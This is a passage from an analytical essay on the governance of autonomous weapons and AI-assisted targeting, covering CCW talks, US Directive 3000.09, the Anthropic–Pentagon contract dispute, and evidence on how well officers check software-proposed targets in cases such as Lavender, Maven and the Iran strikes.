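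The group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70 by 4 September 2026.

Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots announced a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument, and a government can be open to negotiations without wanting the ban the campaign wants. The count still shows that the opponents of a treaty were a minority.

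Three proposals show how far apart the sides were:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year's meeting of the parties.
- A compromise before the conference would have had states negotiate a protocol by 2028, with 15 days of meetings a year.
- The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

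The United States argued that states can update a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratifications. These are real advantages, but a government can also ignore such a document at any time, and nobody could bring a legal claim against it for doing so.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposed wording was then weakened. On Friday afternoon the proposal was still to negotiate a "framework protocol". Overnight this became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate"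 had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the adopted decision does lack the word "negotiate".

Under that decision, the expert group has two years, with ten days of meetings in each, to draw up an instrument by consensus. Its first session will begin on 1 March 2027. In its report to the 2028 meeting of the parties, the group must recommend whether they should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the September elements.

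Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The Swiss view has some merit, since the group's previous task was to collect elements and it must now write the instrument. But the same governments can use the same rule in 2028 to refuse a protocol, or to accept one without the measures they removed in September.

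### Votes in the General Assembly

A majority can outvote the objectors in the UN General Assembly, though the Assembly's resolutions on such matters do not bind states. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee went further and called on states to begin negotiating. 日本時事新聞 reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Three weeks later the Review Conference declined to begin negotiations.

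A large majority could therefore negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 after the CCW failed to ban them. Løvold thinks supporters will now have to take this route. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September that moving the subject to other forums would deepen divisions. South Korea fears competing sets of rules.

Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. This would avoid a veto on starting negotiations, but the conference would probably still be expected to adopt its result by consensus.

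A separate treaty would bind only its members. It might still influence other states by making certain weapons disreputable, as the Mine Ban Treaty did to some extent, but that pressure would not guarantee that an American or Russian commander reviewed a target.

### Nuclear launch

Several governments that reject a general requirement for human control of weapons accept one for nuclear weapons. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, urged Russia and China to make a similar commitment. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

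These are political commitments that no treaty enforces, but they make no exception for cases where a machine would be faster or more accurate. They have no equivalent of the exception for air defence, where seconds count, even though a president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

Governments give up little by agreeing to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Leaders already want to make these decisions themselves, the decisions would arise very rarely, and a mistake could kill millions of people. By contrast, an army that plans to launch thousands of drones in a day cannot reserve every strike for a senior official. The nuclear commitments therefore show that states can accept an absolute rule, but they are weak evidence that states would accept one for conventional weapons.

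The two commitments also differ in scope. The Lima statement covers the decision to use the weapons, while the 2022 paper also covers the actions that inform that decision, where the most dangerous errors may occur. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack was unlikely to involve so few and reported a false alarm. He had no authority to launch anything, but his superiors might have decided differently if software had sent the warning directly to them as confirmed.

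In 2026 the United States and China appeared to extend the principle beyond nuclear weapons. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In its account of the talks, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), but this referred to AI in general. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no details.

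Even if Bessent's description is accurate, "involved" could mean that an officer approves each target or that a general switches on a system and leaves it running for a month. That same month, the United States argued in Geneva against binding rules that might have settled which meaning applied.

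## Review of a weapon before it is fielded, and United States policy

States have not been able to agree on how far a person must control a weapon in use, but they have long had a duty to examine a weapon before they adopt it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break international law that binds that party.

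### Article 36 reviews

The duty covers weapons that a state buys as well as those it builds, so an army can't simply rely on the seller's assurances. It is unclear whether the duty covers software that only proposes targets. The software isn't a weapon, but an army that starts using it to choose targets has arguably adopted a new method of warfare.

The Protocol leaves the procedure to each state. In the United Kingdom, military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre carry out the reviews. Sweden has long used a delegation of lawyers, officers, doctors and weapons engineers. In the United States, lawyers in the service acquiring the weapon normally review it.

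The reviewers need a technical description of the weapon, its intended targets and manner of use, and test results on its accuracy and reliability. For an ordinary munition, they may also need medical evidence on the injuries it causes. For an autonomous weapon, they need answers to much the same questions as a commander does before a launch. Most of all, they need evidence of how often the weapon mistakes a civilian object for a target, and in what weather and terrain testers measured this.

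The lawyers use this evidence to check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one treaty does for blinding lasers. They also check whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate by nature.

The review ends in a legal opinion that clears the weapon, rejects it, or clears it on conditions. Conditions matter a great deal for autonomous weapons. For example, lawyers might clear a munition that searches for military radars, but only for areas without an airport. The condition works only if it reaches the commander, whether through a manual, training or a limit in the software.

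Reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected use. Soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully, and this doesn't make the weapon itself unlawful.

The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but few are known to carry out these reviews systematically. In its 2006 guide, the ICRC could name only a handful of states with a standing procedure, and most later estimates are around twenty or fewer. The true number may be higher, because Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviews. If a government publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it reviews its weapons carefully or at all.

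### When the software changes after the review

A rifle that has passed its review stays the same rifle, but engineers can change the software in a weapon every week. Suppose testers show a target classifier 3,000 different civilian vehicles and it mistakes none of them for a missile launcher. If the vehicles are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet, the lawyers can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. (With an error rate of exactly one in a thousand, the chance of 3,000 correct results in a row is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent.)

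Then the enemy repaints its launchers, and the engineers retrain the classifier on new footage. The new version may be better overall, but the 3,000 results came from the old one, and the new one may have started to confuse launchers with milk tankers. To support the same claim, testers must repeat the trial with vehicles that the engineers did not use for retraining. If updates arrive every two weeks and a full review takes three months, the army will have stopped using each version before the lawyers finish reviewing it.

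The evidence can also go out of date even if the software hasn't changed, because the enemy may introduce decoys or the army may move from desert to suburbs.

A state could deal with this by approving a range of changes in advance. Engineers could retrain the classifier freely as long as the types of target stayed the same and each version passed a fixed set of tests. Any other change would go back to the lawyers. This seems workable, though the lawyers would be approving a testing procedure and trusting others to follow it. It would not work for a weapon that keeps learning during a mission, because there would be no fixed version to test. The expert group in Geneva did not settle when states must review a modified weapon.

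### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it has reviewed the legality of its weapons since the 1970s and has a detailed public policy on autonomy. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense replaced it in 2023 with *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive is an internal order, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

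The policy covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes mines, cyber tools and systems that are not weapons. This last exclusion appears to apply to software that only proposes targets to an officer.

The central rule requires developers to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or prompt the operator for more input. Its controls must be readily understandable to a trained operator and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

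The armed services must then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After the initial operational tests, they must test further changes to confirm that safety features still work. They must also check that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. This is sensible because a fault in the field needs a fast correction, but faster changes also make earlier test results lose their value sooner.

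The directive does not demand the lowest possible risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

Lawyers must review every purchase or modification of these weapons for compliance with domestic and international law. Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories then need two rounds of approval, each from three senior officials.

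The first approval comes before formal development, when the weapon leaves research and prototyping. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must verify, among other things, that:

- the design lets people exercise appropriate judgement;
- the weapon will keep to the intended time and area;
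- the design and the plan for using it take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- there are plans for realistic tests;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The second approval comes before the weapon is fielded, or put into operational use. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research among the approving officials, who now review results instead of plans. Tests must have shown that the weapon works in realistic conditions, operators must have adequate training, the final legal review must be complete, and someone must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures.

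A modified weapon goes through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". Adding fuel lorries to the weapon's targets would probably require repeating both stages, but retraining its classifier on repainted launchers probably would not.

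### The exemptions and the waiver

Four categories of weapon do not need the senior approvals, though the rules on testing and legal review still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects;
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, on the same two conditions;
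- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a device that jams a drone.

In cases of "urgent military need", any official involved in the senior approvals may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them. As worded, the waiver clause covers only those approvals, so the rules on testing and ordinary legal review still apply. But the clause sets no time limit, and urgent need is most likely to arise in a war, when new weapons will come into use before anyone has much experience with them.

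| Weapon | Are the two senior approvals needed? | Must a person select each target? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that a gunner fires at a tank he has picked out | No | Yes, otherwise it would not be semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically, under supervision | No | No |
| Munitions that search an area for any radar of one type | Yes | No |
| A drone that searches an area for armed people | Yes | No |

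The directive thus requires people to review the system but leaves open whether anyone reviews each target. Having an operator select targets matters mainly because it exempts the weapon from senior approval, which gives developers a reason to keep a person in that role but does not oblige them to. Officials could in principle approve even the drone in the last row if they were satisfied with the tests, the legal review and the role left to human judgement.

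The categories are also less distinct than the table suggests. A homing missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen target will be in its sensor's view. The operator's selection then depends partly on an estimate of what else will be nearby when the sensor switches on.

### Whether the standard is too vague

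Human Rights Watch objected in February 2023 that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgement is or who decides. The new version also deleted several references to "control" and replaced a goal to "ensure" that weapons are robust with one of "sufficient confidence" that they are. It does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones, or police and border forces.

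The organisation also complained about secrecy. A 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review in the directive's first seven years, so the public had no precedent to show what senior officials regard as appropriate. That doesn't prove that the Pentagon evaded its own rules, because it may have had no weapon that needed the review. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through senior review since, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

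The best-known defence comes from Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, confirms that the directive does not contain the words "human in the loop" and that the omission "was intentional". He argues that the term "loop" wrongly implies that a person continuously watches over every weapon, when even many ordinary guided missiles are not watched this way.

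His examples get steadily harder. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected American ships since 1980, has an automatic mode for when there are too many incoming missiles for a person to handle. A commander authorises its use and an operator switches the mode on, so two people exercise judgement, although neither chooses the individual missiles. A future air-to-air missile might use computer vision to look for its target after launch, when nobody could recall it. Here too, a commander would authorise the force and a pilot would fire. Next he imagines an uncrewed aircraft with orders to find and shoot down enemy bombers. The commander who sent the aircraft would be accountable for it. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight, because it would meet a far greater variety of targets and situations.

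Horowitz is right about air defence, and his other examples suggest a sensible principle, that people can decide further in advance when the surroundings are simple and the targets easy to recognise. But this principle and his explanation that appropriate judgement means "an informed human decision before the use of force" are in his article, not in the directive. A different official could accept a less informed decision without contradicting the directive.

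The vagueness also causes trouble inside the Pentagon. Horowitz complains that officers wrongly believe the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop, and that this slows useful work. A June 2026 NOTUS news report, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, quotes a department official making the second mistake a year after Horowitz's article. The official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

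The directive could include a definition without requiring approval of every target. It could, for example, require whoever authorises an attack to know what a careful commander needs to know before launching radar-hunting munitions, including how often the weapon made mistakes in comparable tests. The Phalanx would easily meet that requirement. Human Rights Watch would want more, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but its complaint about vagueness is strong even if one accepts all of Horowitz's examples.

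### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, could support either stricter or looser rules. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". Taken seriously, that requirement would be hard to reconcile with a missile that nobody can recall. Accountability stays with commanders and agency heads.

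Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared that the Pentagon would move too fast and remove people from decisions to kill. Horowitz was less worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

### The Senate's list

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do that in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds a list of what weapons must have:

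- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The weapons would also have to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision that would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The draft would turn the directive's review process into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

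The list is more demanding than the directive. Applied literally, the second item would exclude Horowitz's air-to-air missile and any radar-hunting munition that flies without a radio link. The records would help investigators, who otherwise might never learn why a weapon selected a particular vehicle. NOTUS is right that the draft doesn't say what human judgement consists of. It lists what the machine must make possible, but an operator could have all these features and still let the weapon attack without looking at any target.

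Much would also depend on testing, which the draft assigns to the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds that year. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the attention from Congress but saw important gaps in civilian protection.

The House of Representatives preferred a shorter provision that directs the Pentagon to update its own policy and leaves it more discretion. The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both versions. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the chambers still had differences. The bill was not yet law, so the Senate's list was not binding, and a provision in the June draft may not survive such negotiations.

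### Targeting doctrine and a new command

In the United States, checks on individual targets come mostly from targeting doctrine and the rules of engagement. The joint targeting manual sets out how staffs propose targets, study them, match them with weapons and submit them to a commander for a decision. Officers are supposed to follow this doctrine unless exceptional circumstances justify otherwise. A revision of the manual, which Bloomberg reported in June 2026, could therefore change how people check targets without changing Directive 3000.09.

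The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and to keep adapting them. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo says that if it does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

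A command of this kind would strain the senior review process. If it fielded 200 variants a year that differed substantially from earlier ones, and each needed two approvals, senior officials would face 400 decisions a year, about eight a week. They could approve whole families of weapons at once, leave the detailed review to their staff or use the waiver more often. Each option would speed up fielding, but the officials would know less about the weapons they were approving.

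### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to secure limits on autonomous weapons by contract. The armed forces were using its model Claude on classified networks, under terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions.

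Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He said that today's AI models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved, though he accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be vital for national defence. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

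The two sides said they wanted much the same thing in practice and disagreed about who should have the power to guarantee it. The Pentagon had a fair point that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how a country fights. But nothing obliges a company to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the law doesn't clearly require a person to approve each target.

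Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Both rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier, and neither court decided what human control a weapon needs.

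OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown and published some of the terms. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That restriction may seldom apply, because Directive 3000.09, the main department policy on the subject, requires an opportunity for human judgement and doesn't mention a human in the loop. OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the 2023 version of the directive, so a later revision would not loosen the terms. This could matter now that a revision is due, though it can only preserve what the 2023 version requires.

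OpenAI also relied on a technical limit. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves. That limit is an obstacle for a munition that has to work under jamming, less of one for a drone that stays connected, and none for software that draws up a list of targets before take-off.

By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The agreements presumably allow any lawful use, given Hegseth's order.

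The June memorandum then limited every supplier's control over AI systems on which the military depends. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade such a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely see this as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

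### What a supplier's contract can secure

A contract can specify what the supplier itself will do. The company can decline to adapt a model for weapons, keep the model off certain hardware, or reserve the right to withdraw if the customer breaks the terms. The contract can't bind the customer's other suppliers, so if one company refuses, the customer may simply use another company's software in the weapon.

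The contract is also hard to enforce. The company may be unable to see what happens on a classified network, and its usual remedies, ending the contract or suing, come long after any attack. Under the June memorandum, the company should not have the technical power to switch the system off. People who live where the weapon is used are not parties to the contract and normally can't enforce it.

It can also be unclear whether a model is part of an autonomous weapon, for example when one company's model labels vehicles in a video and another firm's software decides which of them to attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, attributes part of the confusion to disagreement over what the term means. A ban on fully autonomous weapons also does not cover decision support. Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours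 of the American campaign against Iran, and Anthropic's exception did not apply as long as officers formally approved the targets.

Suppliers could do more good by promising to share information. They often know better than the customer how a model fails, and the lawyers and officials who review a weapon need to know this too. A contract can require the company to hand over its test results, report newly discovered faults and give notice before each update. The June memorandum even helps here, because if suppliers need approval to materially change a system, reviewers have a chance to learn that software they cleared is about to change.

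## How well people check targets that software proposes

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about weapons that attack with no human involved, but the armed forces were using Claude in a system where software proposes targets and officers approve or reject them. How well this protects civilians depends on how many wrong proposals the officers catch, and the evidence on that is mostly discouraging.

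### From sensor data to a strike

The best-documented example is the American Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. Palantir supplies the main software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works, using public demonstrations, interviews and company documents.

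| Step | What the software does | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents | One map in place of many separate displays |
| Detection | Finds objects and labels them | A yellow box around, say, a truck, with a label that an analyst can confirm or correct |
| Selection | Sets the truck beside the positions of friendly forces and civilians | The truck in its surroundings, and the option of making it a target |
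| Matching | Ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike it | A list with time to strike, distance and fuel |
| Approval | Transmits the order | The chosen target and weapon |
| Assessment | Brings in new footage | What the strike hit |

In a planned campaign, staff also check targets against a list of protected sites, estimate civilian deaths and consult a lawyer. Those checks come from targeting doctrine, so their quality depends on the army, not the software.

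Each successive reviewer is further from the evidence. The analyst who confirms the label can look at the footage, but the officer who approves the strike may see little more than the confirmed label and a ranked list, and has to trust that somebody checked the footage properly. Language models such as Claude add a further step between the officer and the evidence, because officers can ask questions in ordinary language and get a summary of thousands of detections, too many to read themselves.

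In principle the software could improve review. Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts have far more time to think. But an army can also use the saved time to strike more targets with fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it gives evidence only of the speed.

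A decision-support system falls outside most of the rules on autonomous weapons because an officer formally chooses the target. The definition that states adopted in Geneva excludes such systems, and Directive 3000.09 apparently does too. In the United States, a munition that searches for one type of radar therefore needs two rounds of approval from senior officials, while software that proposes a thousand people as targets, whom officers then confirm in seconds, needs neither round. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I still requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, regardless of who or what proposed it, but it sets no minimum for how long they must look or what evidence they must see.

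### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, checking only that the target was male, although staff knew that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes testimony from an officer who handled dozens of targets a day and admitted to contributing nothing beyond "a stamp of approval".

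The army itself reportedly arrived at the 10 per cent figure by checking a sample of several hundred names by hand. Checking the target's sex made some sense because the armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could catch a case where a fighter's wife was carrying his phone, but it would miss a man who shared a fighter's name or had acquired a fighter's old phone. The officers described both kinds of error.

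The army disputes most of this. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that the army called some of the claims "baseless" and said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. The army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. An interview with Abraham in the AI Incident Database includes the army's statement that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify targets. The same page quotes a November 2023 acknowledgement that the army used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

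The testimony and the denial are partly compatible. An army can require analysts to examine each target independently, and its officers can ignore that rule when their superiors want more targets. The army has described its rules but does not seem to have published figures for review times or errors. The testimony comes from only six anonymous witnesses, and all their accounts came through one reporter. UPI (2024) wrote that The Guardian had confirmed the report, but Fortune (2024) explains that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian, so both outlets relied on the same witnesses.

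If both figures in the testimony are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This estimate rests on disputed numbers and does not show how many of those people the army attacked. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, argues that an army that uses such lists on a large scale needs a written procedure for checking them and must be able to show outsiders that officers followed it. It argues that this holds whether officers took 20 seconds or 200 to check a target.

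### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Some claims about AI's part in these strikes are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| American forces used AI to help select targets | Official statements. The commander of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, spoke of "advanced AI tools" without naming any, and other senior officials named Maven |
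| Claude helped to identify targets | Press reports, including one in the Wall Street Journal |
| People made every final decision | The same commander's statement, with no published records to support it |
| Reviewers had too little time | Inference from the number of targets |

RTÉ reported that the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the officials who named Maven said it identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. These accounts do not show how long anyone spent on a target or how many proposals officers rejected.

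A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each because many teams work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the list long before the war.

One target on the first day was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. Preliminary findings in March held the United States responsible. People familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people rather than AI. A later Los Angeles Times report, summarised by The Decoder, said an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the people choosing targets missed the analyst's note because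 the military's systems were not connected. Egypt Independent carried an official's account that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

It is therefore not established that Maven or Claude proposed the school. The case still shows that a reviewer could study a file carefully and approve the strike anyway if the information in it was out of date. According to Semafor, recent satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer with the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

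During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, takes the detail about Maven from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and notes that the American military rejected the survivor's claim. If the survivor is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that the commander then mistook for a threat. Without the software, the commander might never have faced that decision. Shabibi also analysed American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm there, but outsiders cannot isolate its effect because the military keeps secret which strikes used it.

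Even the military may not be able to measure how often its officers catch mistakes made by targeting software, because that requires a record of which targets the software proposed. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's technology chief said that algorithms had helped to find the targets that night. A spokesperson later told Airwars that there was no indication of AI use in the strike that killed al-Rawi, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of those the technology chief had described.

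### How many wrong approvals remain

Suppose the software proposes N targets, a share e of them is wrong, and reviewers catch a share d of the wrong ones. The number of wrong approvals is then

N × e × (1 − d).

If software proposes 1,000 targets, 10 per cent of them are wrong and reviewers catch 30 per cent of the wrong ones, they stop 30 wrong attacks and approve 70. Reviewing all 1,000 targets takes about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each. Five minutes each would take 83 hours in total, or a little over eight hours for each of ten officers, and an army able to carry out 1,000 strikes could surely assign that many to the review.

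By the same formula, wrong approvals rise in proportion to the number of proposals. If staff working by hand could propose only 100 targets in the same period, with the same error rates, they would approve 7 wrong ones. To keep the number at 7 with 1,000 proposals, reviewers would have to catch 93 per cent of the errors instead of 30. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, so the larger N is intended.

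The catch rate d is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong proposals rest on outdated records, as the Minab strike seems to have done, and the other 40 contain errors visible in the footage. A reviewer who sees only the footage and the records might catch 30 of the visible errors and none of the others, leaving 70 wrong approvals. Doubling the review time might raise the number caught to 36, leaving 64 wrong approvals. With the original review time, fresh satellite images that exposed half of the outdated records would leave 40.

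A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If two people each independently catch 30 per cent of wrong targets, together they catch 51 per cent and approve the other 49 per cent. Reviewers who look at the same screen will tend to miss the same errors, and if the second knows that the first has approved a target, the second check may add almost nothing.

### Trained crews in 2003

Air-defence crews had these problems long before modern AI. The Patriot, an American missile system, classifies aircraft and missiles from their radar tracks and can recommend firing or fire automatically. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen after the system misclassified the jet as an anti-radar missile. Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely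 reported a ballistic missile.

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had completed their training, but the training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed. The crew believed a missile was coming at them, which put them in a much harder position than an officer checking a list in an office. Still, the shootdowns are a reason to doubt that professional training protects people from automation bias unless it includes practice at catching the machine's errors.

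### What the experiments found

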